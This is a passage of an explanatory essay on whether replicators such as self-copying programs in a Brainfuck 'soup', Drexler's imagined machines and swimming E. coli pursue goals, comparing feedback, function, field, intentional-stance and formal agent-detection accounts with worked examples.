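The two men were using different baselines. If the script takes up 1,000 bytes, a random string of that length matches it with a probability of 2^(−8,000). This will never happen in practice, but a complete human programmer forming by chance is even less likely, so Flint is right about a universe that starts from random matter. But on a planet that already has programmers, nearly every working script comes from one of them, so Rischel is right about where to look for the cause of an attack.

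Even so, his reply changes the conjecture. Wentworth's version places the model inside the system that does the steering. If a model in the system's past is enough, a bottle cap qualifies because an engineer designed it. The weaker claim might still be true and interesting, but it no longer predicts what you would find inside the system. A model in the past also can't respond when somebody fixes the flaw.

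Freitas thought grey goo highly unlikely to arise by accident, so its maker would be whoever designed it. Nobody designed the dog tumour or the frog fungus, so the only candidate for their maker is natural selection.

### Natural selection as the maker

The last item on Flint's list was an animal species that spreads from its first home and changes the places it colonises. He suggested treating all the generations that underwent natural selection before the spread as the system, and the animals that spread as something like its messages or missiles. This seemed to him a robust but slow form of remote control. He added that someone might say natural selection has a world model and a planning process.

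Adam Jermyn found natural selection the most confusing of the examples. He thought it "kind of has a world model", because organisms have DNA that suits the world they live in. It also seemed to him to have a kind of planning process, though an extremely short-sighted one, in which individuals choose mates. He concluded that any such claim needs caveats, so he suspected that "world model" and "planner" might not be the right concepts.

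Natural selection preserves a biased sample of the variants that mutation and genetic mixing produce, because some variants leave more descendants than others. If one in eight equally common variants survives, the genome gains three bits of information about the conditions at that time. This information comes only from the past, but it may be useful in new places that resemble the old ones. Marbled crayfish are thriving in Madagascar's rice fields with genes that natural selection shaped mainly in the waters of Florida and Georgia.

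Unlike a planner, natural selection isn't given a goal. When a dog breeder wants shorter legs, the goal comes from the breeder. Selection also tests a variant only through its actual life and reproduction, with no evaluation beforehand. It tends to remove any change that reduces reproduction now, even if the change would pay off a hundred generations later. Selection had shaped reindeer for many thousands of years, yet those on St Matthew Island ate the lichen they would need in winter. Cane toads likewise became faster without anything predicting where the invasion front would be.

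Flint offered another example in which modelling appears gradually. A computer sends out simple robots every day to collect a resource. Each evening it picks the robots that collected the most and builds more like them for the next day. Nothing in this process is clearly a world model or a planner. In a second version, the computer also collects video from the robots and trains a predictor to estimate how well a new design would do. It then searches for designs with high predicted performance. This version has an obvious model, the predictor, and an obvious planner, the search, but both were added to speed up a job that the first version did without them.

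Flint suspected that building an explicit model and searching over it is only one way to organise information for action, and the one human engineers happen to have settled on. If so, the conjecture may be true of the things engineers build but false of natural selection. Its defenders could count selection as a model and planner, but then they would have to count any process of trial and error, including one that has never represented a possibility it didn't try.

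### Replicators from random programs

Natural selection also needs something that already reproduces, so it can't explain the first replicator. Computer experiments are one way to study how one might begin. Many earlier experiments, such as Tierra in the early 1990s, started with a replicator the programmer wrote, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random programs.

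Their main experiment uses a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long, written in a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and another, zero, is used to end loops. The instructions move two pointers along a tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a loop. A program and its data share the same tape, so a program can overwrite itself.

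In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair into a 128-byte tape, runs it for a limited number of steps and splits it in two again. By default, it also changes 0.024% of bytes at random. No rule rewards copying, but if the first half of a tape happens to contain a loop that copies itself onto the second half, one copy becomes two. Such a loop is about as blind as a replicator can be, because it overwrites the other program regardless of what that program contains.

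To detect a takeover, the researchers measured how well the soup could be compressed beyond what the frequencies of individual bytes would allow. Random bytes compress badly, while thousands of copies of one program compress very well. Their results were:

| Experiment (1,000 runs each) | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Random start, 16,000 epochs | about 40% |
| The same, with no mutations and a fixed pattern of pairings | about 50% |
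| Random start, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| One handwritten replicator added, 128 epochs | 22% |

The last row shows that most single replicators fail. Half the time, a replicator's first partner is placed in front of it, and the partner's code may destroy it. Dividing 0.3% by 22% suggests that about 14 soups in 1,000 contained a replicator at the start or acquired one soon after. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly from programs modifying themselves and each other, rather than from lucky starts or random mutations.

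Two of the same researchers have since revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests each program directly. It runs a program against random partners through a chain of five copies, repeats this several times, and counts how many of the 64 bytes the copies reliably share. A program passes if they share at least 48. This distinguishes when a replicator first appears from when it takes over the soup.

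The soup needed about 2.5 million interactions, or 5 million programs tested, to produce its first replicator. Drawing completely random programs, with no interaction, took 29 million, about six times as many. But random drawing needed fewer programs than the soup when the bytes were chosen more carefully. When half the bytes were instructions on average, one replicator appeared in every 450,000 programs. Also favouring the byte 64, which helps to set the pointers one program apart, reduced this to 94,000.

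Knierim and colleagues also blocked interactions that combined too many previously copied pieces. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over. Replicators therefore need interaction to spread but not to appear. The result also weakens the comparison between short and long runs in the 2024 paper. A starting soup contains 131,072 programs, while a run of 16,000 epochs produces up to two billion modified ones, so the long runs had far more chances to produce a replicator by any method.

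One in 29 million corresponds to about 25 bits, so getting a replicator doesn't require specifying all 512 bits of a program. A great many of the possible programs are replicators. This matters more to Rischel's argument than whether interaction or mutation produces one first. He held that only a programmer could make the starting state of a self-spreading program likely. In the soup, nobody writes the replicator or knows what it will look like, yet two runs in five end in a takeover.

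How far this applies depends on how much the researchers built into the soup. They chose a language in which a single instruction copies a byte, and they let every program run without needing energy or materials. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts systems whose rules do much of the construction with systems like John von Neumann's, whose rules are simple and general, so the replicator has to contain its own constructor. The Brainfuck soup is in between, since the language provides the copy instruction but the replicator must supply the loop that repeats it.

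Whether replicators arise can depend on the programming language. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes. They found a 25-byte replicator in a related language. When they put a handwritten replicator into a soup of either language, its copies often took over quickly, but no replicators arose from random programs even after billions of executions. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator explains a large part of the difference, but not all of it.

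A bacterium's genome is far longer than any of these programs, and the experiments don't show how chemistry could produce a bacterium. They also don't make accidental grey goo more plausible, because Freitas's minimal device would have to find its own materials and energy, while a replicator in the soup always has another 64 bytes beside it to write on.

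## What distinguishes copying from pursuing a goal?

A program that overwrites its neighbours in a Brainfuck soup might seem to want to spread. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to decide whether a system literally wants something, based on how it works, where it came from, or what it would do under different conditions.

We can compare these proposals using two replicators. One is the simplest form of Drexler's imagined machine, which runs the same tape every time and builds copies until the feedstock runs out. The other is an *E. coli* cell that swims towards sugar and tumbles when the sugar level falls.

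### Signals from the goal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, writes that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to narrow the gap between the current state and a goal. A homing torpedo does this by steering towards the sound of a ship, whereas a clock's hands move in an orderly way but not towards any final state.

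Drexler's machine does have a final state, which is a finished copy. But if the arm just follows the tape, nothing about the unfinished copy affects its next movement, so the machine isn't purposeful on this account. If the arm also checked whether each atom had stuck and tried again when it hadn't, it would be using negative feedback, and the machine would count as purposeful. The enzyme that copies DNA in *E. coli* does something similar when it removes a mismatched base. But it responds to whether a base matches its partner, not to how many bacteria there are.

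A population's growth slows as it approaches the largest number that the dish supports. This can also look like feedback, but it isn't the kind needed to pursue a goal. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch explained in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that the 1943 theory depended on information, not energy, going around a circuit. Drexler's machines stop because they run out of material, and no signal compares their number with a target.

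The swimming bacterium more easily counts as pursuing a goal, because its movement changes the sugar level around it and the sugar level changes its movement. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow put an amoeba following a chemical in the class of feedback without prediction, and the bacterium seems to belong there too. A cat chasing a mouse is in a higher class because it runs towards where the mouse will be.

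Critics of the theory pointed out that people also pursue things that aren't there. Someone can search an empty drawer for matches, and no signal from the matches can be guiding that search. A bacterium can't search for sugar in this sense, since only sugar that reaches its receptors affects it.

### What a part is for

A different tradition explains purpose by history. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing X is to do Z if two conditions hold:

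1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts pump blood, and animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function. Hearts also make a noise, but that isn't why animals have them. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) develops a related theory, in which a thing's function depends on what its ancestors did that helped them get copied. A deformed heart that has never pumped therefore still has the function of pumping.

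On these theories, copying may be what a replicator's parts are for. The bacterium has its DNA-copying enzyme because the same enzyme copied its ancestors' DNA. The function of its swimming apparatus is to bring it to food, which supports more copying. The arm of Drexler's first machine gets its function from the designer, who put it there to place atoms. In the thousandth generation, the arm is also there because earlier arms placed atoms and so built more arms.

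By Wright's definition, the copying loop in the first replicator to form by chance in the soup has no function, because the loop isn't there as a result of what it does. The identical loop in its first copy does have a function, because copying put it there, even though both programs behave the same way.

Function is therefore a poor guide to whether a system pursues a goal. Christopher Boorse used a leaking gas hose as a counterexample to Wright's account of function. A scientist notices the leak, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, and it knocked him out because it was there, yet nobody would call this its function. Even something that does have a function may not pursue a goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't look for another way to move the blood when an artery is blocked.

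### Direction from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea also thinks purpose depends on something outside the system, but in its present surroundings rather than its past. *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023) describes goal-directed things as persistent, meaning they return to a course after a disturbance, and plastic, meaning they find that course from many starting points. These two properties are close to Flint's requirements for an optimizing system. McShea attributes both to a "field", a larger structure that surrounds the moving thing and directs it.

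For the bacterium, the field is the cloud of sugar spreading from its source. The cloud surrounds the cell wherever it starts and gives it a direction to follow. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, adds that whatever is inside the field must be partly free to wander, and that goal-directedness appears when this freedom and the field's direction are in balance. The bacterium's random tumbles fit this description well.

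Drexler's machine in uniform feedstock has no such field, because every direction is the same. If you push it to another spot, it builds its next copy there. A colony of these machines is harder to classify. It is surrounded by a boundary between used and unused feedstock, and it expands across that boundary and refills any gap you make. A defender of field theory could therefore call the colony somewhat goal-directed while denying that any single machine in it is.

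McShea accepts consequences of this kind. He argues that most evolutionary trends, though not all, would also count as goal-directed to some degree. He denies that this implies any guiding intention.

The theory has trouble explaining behaviour that continues when the field is gone. *Field goals* argues that a sunflower whose head follows the sun would stop moving without the sun's rays, because it would have no direction. But young sunflowers swing back towards the east during the night. Plant biologists reported in 2016 that sunflowers under a fixed overhead light kept swinging back and forth for several days, and attributed this to an internal clock. The inside of the bacterium matters too, since a mutant without working receptors can get no direction from the same sugar cloud.

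### When talk of beliefs and desires helps

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways an observer can predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses physics, as when you predict how a stone will fall. The design stance assumes that a system will do what its designer intended, which is enough for an alarm clock. The intentional stance works better for a chess opponent, because you assume that she wants to win and will choose good moves. Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that the intentional stance predicts its behavior.

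*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses several of Dennett's examples. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "turn on the heat below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. But for a computer that plays the board game Go, saying that it wants to win is much shorter than listing its millions of internal numbers.

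The intentional stance is little help in predicting what Drexler's machine will do. If you have read the tape, you already know the arm's next movement without assuming that the machine wants to make copies. The stance is more useful for the bacterium. If you assume that the cells want sugar, you can predict that they will gather around a sugar cube without knowing anything about receptors, although you can't predict when a particular cell will tumble.

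Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation. They start with even odds that a system is a "device", which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or an "agent", which chooses nearly the best actions for some goal. After watching its behaviour, the probability that it is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_agent is the probability of the behaviour averaged over many possible goals, and M_device is its probability averaged over many possible rules. Both averages can give more weight to simple goals and rules.

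The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was over 200 million times as likely as the agent explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was more than 900 times as likely. The agent explanation was also more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, even though an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

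A made-up example shows how the calculation could treat a fixed replicator. Suppose its tape has 10,000 bits, while the goal "make as many copies as possible" takes 50 bits to state. The goal leaves 100 bits of the arm's movements undetermined for each copy, because some atoms could go on in a different order. Explaining the first copy then takes 10,000 bits if the replicator is treated as a device, but only 150 if it is treated as an agent. The rule on the tape also explains every later copy, while the agent explanation needs another 100 bits for each. By the hundredth copy, the agent explanation takes 10,050 bits, so the device explanation is shorter.

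This assumes that the observer can work out the best way to build a copy without any computation. Orseau and colleagues note that this assumption can make everything look like an agent, and suggest giving complicated goals less weight to compensate. The bacterium would probably count as a device in their test, because the rule "tumble more when sugar is falling" predicts its zigzag path, while an agent that knew where the sugar was would swim straight there.

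### Making copying backfire

Both explanations so far need only fit what the system actually does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that this isn't enough. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

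Their basic example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now change the world so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and let the mouse learn this from repeated trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese switches to the left.

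The method distinguishes ordinary variables, such as where the mouse ends up on one occasion, from "mechanism" variables, which describe how the ordinary variables depend on each other. The mouse's rule for choosing and the slipperiness of the ice are both mechanisms. To look for agents, an experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether another changes in response.

To apply this to a replicator, suppose its possible goal is the number of copies tomorrow morning. Normally, more copying today means more copies tomorrow. But suppose the dish releases a lethal antiseptic when the population exceeds one billion. Drexler's machine doubles every 1,000 seconds, so one machine becomes 537 million after 29 doublings. The thirtieth doubling, at eight hours and twenty minutes, takes the population past a billion, and by morning no copies are left. A population that stopped after 29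 doublings would still have 537 million copies in the morning.

The fixed machine makes the thirtieth doubling in both dishes. Repeating the experiment a thousand times with new machines wouldn't change the instructions on the tape. The machine therefore fails the test and isn't an agent under this definition.

Adding a counter that stops copying after 29 generations lets the population survive in the rigged dish, but only because that limit happens to suit the dish. The counter also stops the population at 537 million in the ordinary dish, where it could have grown much larger. To pass the test, the machine would have to stop copying in the rigged dish and continue in the ordinary one.

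Even a difference between the dishes could be misleading. Suppose the rigged dish leaks a little antiseptic vapour, which slows the machines. Kenton and colleagues exclude this case by also requiring that the response disappear when the system's choice no longer affects the outcome. To test for this, an assistant could add or remove machines every hour to keep the population on a fixed schedule, whatever the machines do. The vapour would still slow them, but a technician who had been limiting growth to avoid the antiseptic would have no reason to continue.

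A real experiment on *E. coli* comes close to this test. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it, and that normal cells were attracted to some chemicals they could hardly use. Where a cell swims depends on what its receptors detect, not on whether reaching the chemical will help it grow or divide.

### Who does the adapting?

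A thermostat also fails the test, because if you replace its heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

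The same conclusion applies to Drexler's machine. If its designer wanted as many copies as possible and knew about the antiseptic, they would include a countermeasure on the tape for the rigged dish. This is close to Rischel's reply about the programmer, but the adaptation test shows that the agent is the designer and the machine together. Once the designer leaves, the machine cannot adapt.

For bacteria, the creation process is natural selection. In a thought experiment, 1,000 rigged dishes each start from one cell, and the survivors provide the founders for the next round. Ordinary populations all die. If one founder carries a mutation that stops its descendants from multiplying past 500 million, its dish survives and supplies every founder in the second round. In ordinary dishes, the same mutation would be outcompeted because other populations would grow far larger. Selection therefore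 changes the rule for when to stop according to the consequences of copying, so bacteria combined with this kind of selection pass the test.

The result depends on selection between dishes. Within one rigged dish, a mutant that ignores the stopping rule leaves more descendants than its neighbours until the antiseptic kills them all. Selection also can't respond if no founder has the right mutation, but a designer who hears about the antiseptic can invent a counter.

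Deciding which variables to treat as mechanisms can matter just as much. Suppose a cell is in a tube with sugar at either the left or the right end. If we treat the sugar's position as a mechanism, the cell seems to adapt, because it goes left when the sugar is on the left and right when it is on the right. If we treat the position as an ordinary variable that the cell observes, the cell doesn't adapt, because it follows the same rule in both cases.

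MacDermott, Fox and colleagues make this criticism in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), using their own version of the mouse example. Two models can describe the same mouse and cheese, but the method finds an agent only in the one that labels some variables as mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues accept the related limitation that whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables in the model.

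### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

Many ways of behaving can be equally successful at a goal, so they choose the most random one for each possible level of success. This avoids assuming anything about the system except its goal and how good it is at reaching it. They then use whichever of these models predicts the real behaviour best. For one decision with k options, the score is

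MEG = max E[ln π*(choice | observation) − ln(1/k)].

Here π* is the model's probability for the choice the system made, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum is over all levels of success.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A bacterium that made the better choice between swimming on and tumbling 80% of the time would score 0.19 per decision. In uniform broth it would score zero for sugar level, because nothing can be goal-directed towards something it can't affect.

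The score for Drexler's machine varies much more. Take one decision, whether to make the thirtieth doubling, and let the goal be more copies tomorrow. Suppose a dye in the broth shows whether the dish is rigged. The fixed machine ignores the dye and always goes on, while a better machine reads it and stops in the rigged dishes. Working through the formula gives these scores:

| Share of rigged dishes | Fixed machine | Machine that reads the dye |
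|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In ordinary dishes, the fixed machine gets the highest possible score because it always does what produces the most copies. When half the dishes are rigged, assuming that it wants copies doesn't help to predict what it does at all. In the last row, the machine destroys itself every time but still gets the highest score, because always doing the worst possible thing is also unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of the measure that makes such scores negative.

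The machine is the same in every row, so the score also reflects its surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues list this among the measure's limitations and suggest that testing systems under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones. The score also depends on the choice of options. If the fixed machine can only copy, k is 1 and the score is always zero.

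The score also depends on which goal is tested. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, so even a falling stone could seem highly goal-directed. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues studied the best routes across a small grid with a cliff. Enlarging the goal from one square to four cut the score from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they had the computer search for the goal that best explained the route, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The route always led to the nearest squares, so a narrower goal explained it better than the real one.

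### Does a replicator want copies?

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote about genes as if they had aims, but he warned readers that this was shorthand for statements about which genes become more common. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in 1979 that genes can't be selfish any more than atoms can be jealous. Dawkins replied that he had defined selfishness by its effects on survival, not by motives.

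Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* focuses on the individual organism. The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argued that organisms carry out the behaviours that selection has built into them and don't try to maximize their reproduction. Yudkowsky's example is taste. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, so liking them helped people survive. People still like ice cream, even though calories are now plentiful in rich countries.

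The two descriptions lead to different predictions. LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They don't, because natural selection can't adjust an individual's tastes to their situation. The article describes evolution as a historical and statistical fact about which ancestors reproduced.

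A low-level description of a system doesn't rule out a goal. The chess computer Deep Blue only executed instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it was trying to win, because its program calculated where moves would lead and chose different moves in positions it had never met. If somebody had changed the rules so that checkmate lost the game, Deep Blue would have kept seeking checkmate until a programmer intervened. So it makes sense to credit it with the goal of checkmate, but not with the goal of winning whatever the rules are.

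The same approach works for living things. *Willpower, Human and Machine* contrasts fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light, with drives such as hunger, which an animal can satisfy in whatever way is available. A hungry person who finds the fridge locked can look for the key or go to a shop. This person is pursuing food, not copies of themselves, and may even be using contraception to avoid having children. Adler's mutants pursue high readings from their receptors, but only in a loose sense. Drexler's machine is more specialized for making copies than either the person or the mutants, but it never looks for another way to make them when its situation changes.

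Dawkins would not have predicted that Adler's mutants would stop swimming towards galactose, so he and Yudkowsky don't disagree about the facts. Dawkins's shorthand describes which genes spread over many generations in conditions like those of the past. It misleads anyone who uses it to predict what one organism will do when those conditions change.

### Disagreements about words and about predictions

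The verdicts on the two replicators are:

| Account | Drexler's fixed machine | Swimming *E. coli* cell |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Not purposeful, unless it checks its work | Purposeful, without prediction |
| Selected function | Its parts are for copying | Its parts are for feeding and copying |
| Field theory | No direction in uniform feedstock | Goal-directed in a sugar cloud |
| Intentional stance | Adds nothing to the tape | Useful for predicting where cells gather |
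| Orseau and colleagues | Device, after enough copies | Probably a device |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent without its designer | Depends on which variables are mechanisms |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Anywhere from zero to the maximum | Above zero in a sugar cloud, zero in uniform broth |

Much of the disagreement is about words. Someone who says that the machine's arm is for copying and someone who denies that the machine has a purpose can expect exactly the same behaviour from it. Likewise, people can disagree about whether a bacterium is an "agent" while expecting it to behave in the same way. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses a deliberately weak definition that allows any goal and includes all living organisms, even bacteria. *Agent*, a page by researchers interested in the agent structure problem, requires a boundary, inputs and outputs, a world model,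 a representation of values and a way of choosing actions. A bacterium has a boundary and inputs and outputs, but at most a trace of a world model.

Where to draw the boundary of the system is also partly a choice of words. Kenton and colleagues can consistently call the machine alone a non-agent and the machine with its designer an agent. But what will happen in a rigged dish depends on whether the designer is still there to change the tape.

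Experiments can settle other disagreements. If direction comes entirely from a surrounding field, movement should lose its direction when you remove the field, but young sunflowers don't behave that way. If a bacterium's goal is food, it should stop swimming towards a sugar it can't digest, but Adler's mutants kept swimming. If Drexler's machine had the goal of making copies, it would change its behaviour in the rigged dish once it had some way to learn about the antiseptic.
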